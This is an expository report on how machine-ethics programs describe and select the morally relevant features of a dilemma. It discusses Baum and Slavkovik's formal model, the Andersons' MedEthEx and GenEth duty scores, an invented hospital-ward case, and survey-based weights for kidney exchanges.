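# How automated ethical reasoning represents the morally relevant features of a dilemma

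## What does a program need to know about a moral situation?

Machine ethics is artificial intelligence research on programs that reason about right and wrong. It began with rule-based systems for narrow tasks, such as advising on a medical decision. It now also covers language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people increasingly turn to these models for moral advice.

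Before any of these programs can reason about a situation, it needs a description of who stands to gain or lose, how these people know each other, what has happened between them, and who can do what to whom. A *morally relevant feature* is a fact that counts for or against an option, or that changes how much another fact counts. Kierans and colleagues call the search for such facts "the feature problem" and found no general method for it in the work they reviewed. They define applying moral norms as producing a judgement together with a justification, which must follow from the principles of some moral theory as applied to the relevant features of the question. A program can therefore reason validly and still give bad advice if its description leaves out a relevant feature, such as a promise one person made to another.

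### From situation to verdict

It helps to separate four steps, though many programs combine them. *Description* puts the situation into words, numbers or some other form. *Selection* picks out the morally relevant facts. *Weighing* determines how much each fact counts, and for or against which action. The *verdict* is the answer, such as to report, stay silent or let someone else decide. The subject here is description and selection, and weighing and verdicts are discussed only where they depend on those two steps.

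Researchers have often skipped straight to the later steps. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complain that most tests of moral competence in language models use tidy cases that already highlight the relevant features. Whoever wrote the case has then done much of the model's work for it. (Several models did worse than people at finding those features once irrelevant detail surrounded them.)

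Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, formalize the later part of this process. They model a moral decision situation as five items, (A, c, F, f, a). A is a finite set of options, c is the context, and F is a set of factors that might bear on the options. The function f takes an option and a context and returns the factors in F that are morally relevant there. The function a takes those factors and returns the permissible options. So f covers selection, and a covers weighing and most of the verdict. No symbol represents description, since someone must supply A, c and F before the model can be applied.

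Their worked example is a moderation program that must decide whether to censor a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". F has six factors: the hour of posting, the author's name, and the facts that the photograph shows a naked child, shows a living person, is in the public domain and is a historically relevant document. Selection removes the hour and the author's name, as one would expect. It also removes the living person, although Baum and Slavkovik's earlier prose account of the same case lists the fact that the woman in the picture is still alive among the salient considerations. They then score the three remaining factors. Censoring gets a plus for the naked child, a neutral mark for the public domain and a minus for historical relevance. Leaving the post up gets a minus for the naked child and a plus for each of the other two. Leaving it up therefore wins by two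 pluses to one, and it is the only permissible choice under a rule that requires at least two pluses.

If the living person is put back and scored the same way as the naked child, with a plus for censoring and a minus for leaving the post up, the count becomes two each and both options pass the threshold. With the same scoring method and threshold, one more selected fact has turned a clear answer into a tie. These are toy numbers, and under some other set of weights the extra fact would change nothing, but nobody can know that without first having the fact.

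The four steps do not always run in order, either. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to systems that learn a weight for each moral perspective in advance, because deliberation often raises a consideration that changes how the situation is understood, and the old weights no longer fit. Such a system can fail, he writes, because "it misunderstood what it was scoring in the first place." He notes that structured case discussions in healthcare have uncovered considerations that the participants had missed. He proposes that the program draw a "moral map" of the stakeholders and salient features before it judges anything, and expand the map as it deliberates. Because this design is conceptual, it supports giving the problem attention but does not show that a map solves it.

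The choice of features also depends on moral theory. Kierans and colleagues note that many theories specify which aspects of a situation count. For example, someone who cares only about consequences will record a promise because of the expectations it raised, while someone who believes in duties will record it because it was a promise.

### Four terms

Philosophers often keep the word *dilemma* for a conflict between moral requirements in which neither overrides the other. Yaacov likewise speaks of genuine dilemmas where every available option is ethically troubling. This report uses the word more widely, for any choice on which moral considerations bear, whether or not it has a clear answer. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, also take what they call a very broad view. Their opening example is a laboratory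 game about money. One player receives $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and hands it to a second player, who may return some or none of it. Nothing in the game is tragic, but many people feel that a second player who keeps everything does wrong. The wider sense is also more practical, because a program that accepted only strict dilemmas would have to judge whether a conflict was hard before it had the facts needed to do so.

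A *representation* is the form in which a program receives a situation, such as a list of numbers, a graph, a set of logical statements or a text. The form limits what information can be included. Conitzer and colleagues show this with a runaway train that will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. They draw the case as a game tree, a diagram of the available actions and how each party fares under each. The two branches are symmetrical, with one death in each. Many people think it matters a great deal whether the bystander kills someone or lets someone die, but the tree has no place to record the difference. They propose the small fix of labelling one action at every decision point as the passive one, though someone has to notice the omission before it can be fixed.

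An *attribute* is a feature of one party or one option taken alone, such as a person's age or the number of deaths. A *relation* holds between two or more parties, as when one is the other's employer. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) relies on attributes. It uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a malfunctioning self-driving car should spare. The model uses a table to describe each of the experiment's twenty characters by yes-or-no features, such as female, elderly and non-human. It then infers how much weight each respondent puts on each feature and calculates the value of an outcome as a weighted sum. The table includes "doctor" as a feature, but because it describes each character separately, it has no entry for the relation of being a particular patient's doctor.

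In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) regard the omission of relations as a general weakness of classical statistical learning, which works from descriptions of objects without the relations among their parts. They advocate a rival method, programs made of logical rules. Their criticism holds for learning from a table of attributes, but not for a language model that reads prose, because nearly every sentence contains relations.

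### An invented case: the ward

In an invented case, a hospital ward manager asks an AI adviser whether to report a junior nurse's medication error. The error did not harm the patient, who does not know about it. The nurse is the manager's friend and once covered for one of the manager's mistakes, and the manager has promised to support the nurse. The manager also decides on the nurse's contract, which the nurse's visa depends on.

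The facts a program needs about a moral situation fall into four groups. An *affected party* is a person, group or other being whose interests or rights an option affects. *Power* is one party's ability to change another's options or outcomes, whether or not that party uses it. *Status* is a person's standing in a social ranking.

| Group | Facts in the ward case |
|---|---|
| Affected parties | The patient, who is unharmed and unaware; the nurse; the manager |
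| Relationships | The manager and the nurse are friends; the manager is the nurse's superior; both are responsible for the patient's care |
| History | The medication error; the nurse's earlier cover for the manager's mistake; the manager's promise of support |
| Power and status | The manager decides on the contract; the visa depends on the contract; the nurse is junior |

If the adviser isn't told about the patient, the case involves only a mistake at work and a loyal colleague, and a private conversation between friends seems like enough. Including the patient adds someone who has a claim to know what happened and no way of finding out.

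If the description leaves out the friendship instead, the case looks like routine supervision, and "report it, as you would for anyone" is a sensible reply. The friendship gives the manager a reason for loyalty and everyone else a reason to doubt the manager's judgement. The best advice may therefore be to let another person decide, which is not an option if the program can only choose between reporting and silence.

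Without the history, friendship is a fairly weak reason to stay silent. The promise and the old favour add an obligation for the manager. They also make it awkward to report the nurse while the manager's own mistake stays hidden, and a reasonable adviser might say that both should be disclosed. Conitzer and colleagues give some support for treating the past as a separate group of features. People condemn acts as ungrateful, disloyal or untrustworthy because of past events, which a list of future consequences leaves out.

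Because of the contract and the visa, a report could lead to the nurse losing the right to stay in the country, and the person who files the report would make that decision. Without them, the nurse would face some embarrassment and perhaps some retraining. One might still report, but would probably want someone else to take charge of the contract first. The old favour looks different too, because a junior nurse who covers for the boss may not have felt free to refuse.

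A reader may disagree with any of these judgements. The argument holds as long as a reasonable person could change the answer after learning the missing facts, and that seems hard to deny for each group. The groups are a convenience, and they overlap. For example, the earlier cover-up belongs to history, but it also left the nurse with knowledge that could damage the manager, which is a form of power over the manager.

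### Why description is already a moral task

Philosophers have long doubted that describing a case is a clerical step that comes before the ethics. Immanuel Kant's test for moral conduct asks whether one could will the rule behind one's action as a law for everybody. Anscombe (1958) argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that this test is useless until someone stipulates what counts as a relevant description of the action. Kant took for granted that the relevant description of a lie is "a lie", but it might equally be "a lie in such-and-such circumstances", which yields a different rule and possibly a different result. She made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, because almost any action can be described in ways that bring it under several principles of utility.

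O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, discusses Anscombe's example of a man moving his arm up and down. By doing so, he pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply, poisons the people in a villa and kills a group of war criminals. All these descriptions of his action are true, but they differ in moral significance. The same is true of the ward case. By staying silent, the manager would keep a promise to a friend, hide an error from the patient who was exposed to it, and repay one cover-up with another. A program with a rule about promises and a rule about honesty towards patients will apply whichever rule matches the description it received.

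People may learn what to look for. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman holds that they acquire "rules of moral salience" in childhood, which alert them to features that need moral attention but do not themselves impose duties. The philosopher John McDowell, whom O'Neill also discusses, relies on a trained capacity to read situations. O'Neill doubts that either idea solves the problem, because one can still ask what shows that the rules or the capacity pick out the *relevant* descriptions. Her doubt also applies to programs, since one can ask why they pick out some features and not others. A designer who fixes the fields of an input form is writing rules of salience for the program, and training a language model on human writing is, roughly, an attempt to give it McDowell's capacity.

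O'Neill also borrows Kant's distinction between determinant and reflective judgement, which shows the limits of a fixed form. In determinant judgement, one already has the category and asks whether the case falls under it, as when a birdwatcher checks whether a bird is a chaffinch. In reflective judgement, the birdwatcher has only the bird and must work out what kind it is. Filling in a form with a box for "patient harmed: yes or no" takes only determinant judgement, and the form doesn't help anyone decide that it should also have a box for the visa.

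A situation has countless true descriptions, so nobody can give the program all of them and leave it to choose what matters. Someone has to decide what to include. The wording matters too. Conitzer and colleagues point to experiments in which people consistently gave different answers to two descriptions of the same problem. In 2017 they ruled out plain prose as an input because programs could not yet read it well enough. Language models can, but a person still writes the description. In the ward, that person is the manager, who has a friend to protect and an old mistake to hide. Even a scrupulous manager might leave out the visa because it seemed to be the nurse's private business.

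A program can also go wrong by adding to the description. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning in language models, includes guidelines for judging how well a response identifies the relevant factors. Under these guidelines, a good response names the key considerations and the conflicts between them, does not dwell on irrelevant factors, and makes no unwarranted assumptions about background conditions, other people's motives or the cultural setting. If it needs an assumption to proceed, it says so openly. An adviser that assumed the nurse was careless, or that the old favour was a corrupt bargain, would not meet this standard. But people must write the specific criteria for each case, so they, rather than the program, choose the relevant features.

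### The main families of representation

Researchers have built several kinds of representation, and each would describe the ward differently. Duty scores give each option a whole number for each duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes GenEth, a tool that draws on expert judgement of cases and records factors such as harm and benefit as integers. Weighted attributes, as in the Moral Machine model, describe each person or outcome as a list of properties whose weights are added up. Causal models are graphs of which events cause which, so they can show whether a harm is a means to an end or a side effect. Structured cases state who did what, to whom and when, in a form that logical rules can use, and many of the systems that Dyoub and colleagues survey use this representation or a similar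 one. With questionnaires and checklists, the person who knows the situation answers set questions, which might prompt a manager to mention the visa when they had not thought to. With free text, the manager describes the situation in their own words and a language model selects the features.

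## Can a dilemma be reduced to scores for duties?

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on duty scores since the early 2000s.

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) start from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that no single principle covers all of ethics. He thought people have several *prima facie* duties instead, meaning obligations that they should try to meet but that a stronger duty can override. Ross listed seven: to keep promises (fidelity), make amends for wrongs (reparation), return favours (gratitude), treat people as they deserve (justice), do good (beneficence), avoid causing harm (nonmaleficence) and develop one's own abilities (self-improvement). When these conflict, he left the answer to intuition. Anderson et al. object that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like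 doing. They propose to learn a procedure for settling the conflicts from cases on which ethicists already agree.

The Andersons had earlier written a program called JEREMY, which follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user names each person an action affects and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure that person will get, from −2 to 2, and how likely this is. The program multiplies the estimates for each person and adds up the results. The Andersons gave up utilitarianism because it can justify killing one person to save five, but they kept some of the arithmetic. In their later work, the score for a duty combines how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. Because the scores are for duties, the program no longer has a separate entry for each person affected, as JEREMY did.

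### MedEthEx: a rule from four cases

MedEthEx, the program in the 2006 paper, handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

The program considers three duties from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. It leaves out fidelity, reparation and gratitude, which depend on what people have said and done before. Anderson and Anderson do recognise that promises matter in care. In *Machine Ethics*, they discuss a care robot that promises to remind its user of a favourite show, and they doubt that it could handle a conflict between that promise and a weightier duty.

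Scores run from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction), and each is defined in words. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. Autonomy has only three possible scores: −1 for trying again to change the patient's mind, +1 for accepting a decision that seems less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

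The Andersons trained the program on four cases. Each bracket in the table gives the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | Accept |
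| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the false belief that he has no cancer | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, out of depression | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | Try again |

The Andersons turn each case into a training example by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's. For the antibiotic this gives (−4, −4, +3), so two duties favour trying again and autonomy favours accepting. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, which the program should reject, so the four cases produce four positive and four negative examples.

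The learning method is *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules. The program searches for a rule that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one, and it keeps the rule as general as it can so that it also applies to new cases. Under MedEthEx's rule, one action is preferable to another if it satisfies any one of four clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for each duty. For example, an action satisfies one clause if it is ahead by at least 1 on nonmaleficence and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy, whatever the difference on beneficence.

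In words, the rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or beneficence severely. Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases of this dilemma, and after training on four of them the program gave the answer they considered correct in the other 14. This is a good result, but the task was small, and in nine of the 18 cases the refusal is fully autonomous and the answer is always to accept it. The correct answers also came from the writings of two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist, so the 14 cases show that the rule extends one view consistently, but not that outside experts share that view.

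Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the action with the largest weighted sum, much like the Moral Machine model in the previous section. The Andersons explicitly rejected such weights, and their own cases show why. If N, B and A are the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3A > 4N + 4B. Challenging the refusal of chemotherapy requires N + B > A, and therefore 4N + 4B > 4A. Together these imply 3A > 4A, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. The learned rule handles both cases because it uses thresholds. It accepts a fully autonomous refusal however much the patient stands to lose, but challenges a refusal of doubtful autonomy when the patient stands to suffer at least a modest harm.

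The Andersons also applied the approach to EthEl, an eldercare program. Dyoub and colleagues report that its main purpose is to remind a patient to take medication in a way that accounts for the relevant duties.

### GenEth: adding a feature when two cases clash

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties and scales in advance. GenEth, a later program, starts with neither and builds both in conversation with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define its parts as follows:

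- A *feature* is an integer for how far something such as harm or benefit is present in an action (positive) or absent from it (negative).
- Each feature has a *duty* either to minimise or to maximise it, and the duty's score is positive if the action satisfies the duty. If harm is present to degree 1, the duty to minimise harm scores −1.
- An *action* is a list of these duty scores (a tuple).
- A *case* is the list of differences between two actions, duty by duty.
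- A *principle* is a set of minimum differences, joined by "and" and "or", that says when one action is preferable to another.

To learn a principle, the program sets every minimum so low that all cases pass, including the negative ones. It then raises the minimums until no negative case passes. If that also excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause that covers it.

Each duty is defined in advance as a duty to minimise or maximise a particular feature, so that feature cannot count for an action in one case and against it in another. A later section discusses this limitation.

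Anderson and Anderson's earlier paper, also titled *GENETH*, follows one of these conversations step by step. It concerns a system that reminds patients to take their medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses. In the ethicist's first case, missing the dose will harm the patient, and the right action is to notify the overseer. When GenEth prompts for the feature that explains this, the ethicist names harm. The program then infers a duty to minimise harm and gives it a range from −1 to +1.

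In the next case, the dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges it preferable not to notify. The ethicist names benefit as the relevant feature. Because the preferable action lacks this benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. The duty must then be to maximise benefit, but that gives no reason to prefer not notifying. GenEth therefore prompts the ethicist for another relevant feature, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

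The next two cases each clash with an earlier verdict. In the third case the dose would bring considerable benefit, and the ethicist chooses to notify the overseer. The scores are the same as for the small benefit, where the verdict was not to notify. GenEth detects the contradiction and lets the ethicist change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit, so that a large benefit scores +2. In the fourth case the benefit is small again, but the patient doesn't answer the reminder. The ethicist wants to notify, because the overseer should know that the patient is not responding. The scores match those of the patient who openly refused a small benefit, so this time the ethicist adds a feature called *interaction*, with a duty to maximise it. Notifying now scores (0, 1, −1, 1) for harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction. Not notifying scores (0, −1, 1,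 −1), so the difference is (0, 2, −2, 2). The program can now separate the two patients with a new clause, Δinteraction ≥ 1, where Δ is the difference on a duty.

This is an advance on a fixed form because the program can show that its own description is too coarse, but it cannot identify what is missing. The ethicist might have replied that a silent patient has not refused anything, which would change the autonomy score, or that silence can be a sign of illness, which would change the harm score. Either answer would remove the contradiction, but they would lead to different advice later. The check also depends on someone entering the case. If nobody thinks of the silent patient, two different situations keep the same scores and GenEth detects no contradiction.

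### The test against ethicists

In the 2014 paper, the Andersons evaluated the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers with those of ethicists who face the same dilemmas. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

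The figure makes the program look somewhat better than it is. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so it was bound to reproduce those verdicts. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person the count falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the other four each agreed with the program on 75% to 89% of the questions. They disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. The Andersons answer that this is a sensitive area where people are less likely to use such a system.

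They also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved." It probably would, but the rewording would also point out features that the ethicists would otherwise have to notice themselves. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object to tidy test cases for language models for the same reason.

### The ward in three numbers

Suppose the ward manager from the previous section uses a program of this kind to score two actions against three duties. The scores below are invented and use a scale from −2 to +2.

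| Duty | Report the nurse | Stay silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Respect the patient's autonomy | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Keep faith with others | −2 | +2 | −4 |

Reporting tells the patient what happened, so it scores +2 for autonomy. It also breaks the promise to support a friend who once did the manager a favour, so it scores −2 for keeping faith. Harm is harder to score because reporting may protect later patients, but the nurse could lose the contract and therefore the visa. The manager thinks the danger to the nurse is somewhat greater and settles on −1.

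The program receives (−2, +4, −4). The friendship and the promise both contribute to the −4, but a formal undertaking to a stranger could produce the same number. The −2 includes the visa, which the manager has already weighed against the safety of patients. A ward where reporting put a patient at moderate risk and the nurse at none could have the same −2. None of the three numbers reflects the fact that the manager also decides on the contract. Any principle the program learns must give all these wards the same verdict, because the three differences are its only input.

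Now suppose the program has learned to prefer reporting when it scores at least 3 points higher than the alternative on autonomy and no more than 3 points lower on keeping faith. With these scores, it does not recommend reporting. If the manager decides that the promise was only a casual kindness and enters −1 and +1 for keeping faith instead of −2 and +2, the difference shrinks from −4 to −2 and the program recommends reporting. The recommendation depends on how seriously the manager takes the promise, which the program does not assess.

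GenEth could recover some of the lost information. An ethicist might enter two cases with identical scores, one from a ward where the nurse's visa depends on the manager and one from a ward where it doesn't, and give them different verdicts. The program would then prompt for a new feature or a wider scale, and the ethicist could add "dependence". The new feature would still be an integer attached to an action, so it could record how much dependence reporting involves but not who depends on whom.

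### Who assigns the scores?

One objection to the method is that whoever assigns the integers has already made the moral judgments. The Andersons' training cases support this. The man who refuses chemotherapy will die some months sooner. Their table counts this as a harm (−1 for nonmaleficence) and also as a missed benefit (−1 for beneficence), because he loses the chance of a somewhat longer life. But dying sooner and not living longer are the same fact. If the scorer had counted it only as a missed benefit of the same size, the case would have had the same scores as that of the man with the virus, where the right answer was to accept the refusal. So the program learned to treat the two men differently because someone had decided that lost months of life are a harm. That decision may well be right, but it is a moral judgment made before the program learned anything.

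GenEth makes this dependence even clearer. The ethicist had already reached a verdict and scored a large benefit +2 to fit it, so the scores can't serve as independent evidence for the verdicts. The Andersons would not object to fitting scores this way, because they follow John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, which uses judgements about cases to revise general principles and vice versa.

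Anderson and Anderson reply that the scores make the moral reasoning explicit and open to checking. When ethicists disagree about a case, they say, GenEth shows whether the ethicists see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or give them different relative weight. The program also catches contradictions, and a user can trace any clause of a principle back to the cases behind it. This is a good but limited reply. Readers can see that the lost months were entered twice only because the Andersons published the scores, and they couldn't have found this if an experienced doctor had made the same judgement without stating it.

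However, readers can see the double entry only because the paper prints each patient's story next to the numbers. From (+1, +1, −1) alone, nobody could tell that two of the entries were based on the same months. Two people can also agree on a −1 for different reasons, and the scores then hide their disagreement. So the reply seems to require keeping the full description with the scores, in which case the scores summarize the representation but can't replace it.

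The Andersons partly set this problem aside. They call matters such as time and probability *meta-features*, which affect the values of features and so belong to whatever part of a system works out those values. In MedEthEx, an interface did some of that work by asking the user questions based on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma and converting the answers into scores. Users no longer pick the integers themselves, and those who give the same answers get the same scores. But whoever wrote the questions now makes that judgement, without having seen the ward.

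More duties would at least separate some of the considerations. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues instead that a properly programmed agent may eventually need only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means securing a good enough level of expected well-being. The manager's trouble with the harm score would then extend to the entire case, since the promise, the patient's right to know and the visa would all have to go into the same number. In an interview published as *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson granted that utilitarians might regard net good as the only relevant feature, but argued that a longer list may be needed to show the reasoning behind a decision. His argument is stronger if the purpose of the scores is to let people check them.

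How well such checking works depends on whether different people would score the same case the same way. The Ethical Turing Test didn't measure this, because it compared verdicts and the ethicists never assigned scores. A more direct test would be to have several people assign integers to the same written cases before anyone tells them which action is right, and then compare the integers.

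## Who decides which features count?

If one ethicist's choice of features and scores looks too personal, a designer can ask many people instead, a method researchers call *preference elicitation*. People say what matters to them or choose between options, and a statistical model turns their answers into numbers. Much of this work concerns donor kidneys because they are scarce, computers already help match donors with patients, and a choice between two patients is easy to put in a survey.

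Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, started with an open question and ended with a changed algorithm for *kidney exchanges*. These exchanges serve patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. An exchange looks for groups of patient-donor pairs that can swap kidneys. Most exchanges prioritize some matches over others, using weights that a committee often sets ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues wanted a more principled source for the weights.

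### An open question and a cut-off

Researchers asked 100 people recruited on the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four patient attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded anything the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and anything that more people rejected than supported, which left eight categories.

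| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Whether the patient has dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Likely length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude (such as mental readiness for surgery) | 6 | 0 |

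Support drops sharply after general health, so the team took only the top three categories forward.

These numbers reflect what came to people's minds, which may differ from what they would accept. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 people might have said yes to criminal record if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.

The cut-off removed most of the features that connect a patient to other people. It dropped having dependents, which is a relation; a criminal record, which is history; and societal contribution, which is close to status. The three remaining categories each describe one patient alone, although past drinking later returned as part of behavioural health. The cut-off also removed attitude, although nobody objected to it, and kept age, which drew the most objections.

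Choosing features by how many people mention them favours those that are common and easy to think of. Suppose someone asked 100 people what should matter when a ward manager decides whether to report a nurse's error. Most would probably mention harm to the patient. Few would think to mention that the nurse's visa might depend on the manager, and a minimum number of mentions would exclude that feature even if everyone who heard about it thought it decisive.

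### From choices to weights

For the next survey, the team reduced each category to two alternatives. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, choosing who should get the only kidney.

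To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which treats every choice as a contest between two players. Each player i has a score pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

One illustration uses three imaginary patients, *a*, *b* and *c*. Out of 100 people, 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. If *a* has a score of 1, the best-fitting scores are about 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. With these scores, the model predicts that *a* is chosen over *b* with probability 1 / (1 + 0.57), or 64%, *a* over *c* with probability 71%, and *b* over *c* with probability 59%.

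The predictions are slightly off because the model puts all three patients on one scale, so the odds have to multiply. The odds of *a* over *b* are 63 to 37, or 1.70, and those of *b* over *c* are 58 to 42, or 1.38. Together they imply odds of 2.35 for *a* over *c*, or 70%, compared with the observed 72%. The misfit is tiny here, but it would be large if people cared about one thing when comparing *a* with *b* and another when comparing *b* with *c*.

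In the real survey, the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored highest, at 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored lowest, at 0.003. So respondents held heavy drinking against a patient more than they did skin cancer in remission.

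A ratio of 1 to 0.236 between these scores means that about 81% of choices should favour the top patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn against reading it to mean that the top patient matters more than four times as much. The ratio doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. As a survey approaches unanimity, it grows without limit, even if everybody thinks the difference between the patients is slight.

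### What the weights do in the algorithm

Partly for this reason, the team used the scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients that the exchange can match, ignoring the profiles. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that match that many patients.

Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. The standard algorithm leaves out one of the two type B patients more or less arbitrarily, while the new one leaves out the patient with the lower score. Given a choice between a three-way swap and a two-way swap, the new algorithm would take the three-way swap whoever the patients were, because survey respondents were never asked to weigh two patients against three.

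Using the scores to break ties had a large effect on which profiles were matched in the team's simulations. They ran each algorithm 20 times over five simulated years. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, but the standard algorithm treated all profiles about equally, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference, so the ranking mattered in this use but the precise weights hardly did. The ranking could reflect only the three features that remained after the cut-off.

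The effect fell almost entirely on pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. An elderly heavy drinker in one of these pairs became much less likely to get a match, while a similar patient in an easier pair lost little. The respondents had approved of using age and drinking to set priority, but nobody had asked them whether these should count mainly against patients in hard-to-match pairs.

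Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights. They say a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They also say medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

### Would people choose the same way tomorrow?

Surveys of moral preferences usually question each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned the same people up to ten times over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the layout shuffled. Many participants dropped out, leaving 19 people in one study and 52 in the second.

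One of the repeated pairs in the larger study looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Patient A received 63% of the choices. The average participant picked their own more frequent choice 86% of the time and the other patient 14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants switched like this around 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, and about 1% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

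Close calls explain more of the inconsistency in people's answers than carelessness does. The researchers estimated each participant's weights and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' total scores. Choices were less stable when the gap was smaller (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43 on the controversial pairs). Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. A survey with forced choices and no repeated questions will record a near tie as a preference.

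The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs. But 60 answers are not much to fit a model to. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule without error, the models from different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of pairs. Fitting could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement, and the rest suggests that people vary in how they decide.

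This instability may matter less for a tie-breaking rule based on hundreds of people, because individual changes of mind could cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether they do. They also fixed the features in advance, so their finding is only about how people weigh features. It is still an open question whether people would name the same features from one week to the next.

### Reasons that a weighted sum misses

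Even perfectly stable choices may not show how people reached them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney and why. Ten treated a feature non-linearly, for example by using a threshold, depending on why they thought it relevant. Some simplified a case by focusing on a few features, and some gave patients points for favourable attributes. Four changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some of these said that more information about the patient might change their decision.

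A threshold can represent the view of someone who cares whether a patient has children at home, because a child would lose a parent, but doesn't care how many. A model with a fixed weight per child would give a parent of four twice the credit of a parent of two. It might still predict most of this person's choices, since many pairs of patients would not test the difference. The Andersons met the same limitation in their medical cases and responded by learning thresholds instead of weights.

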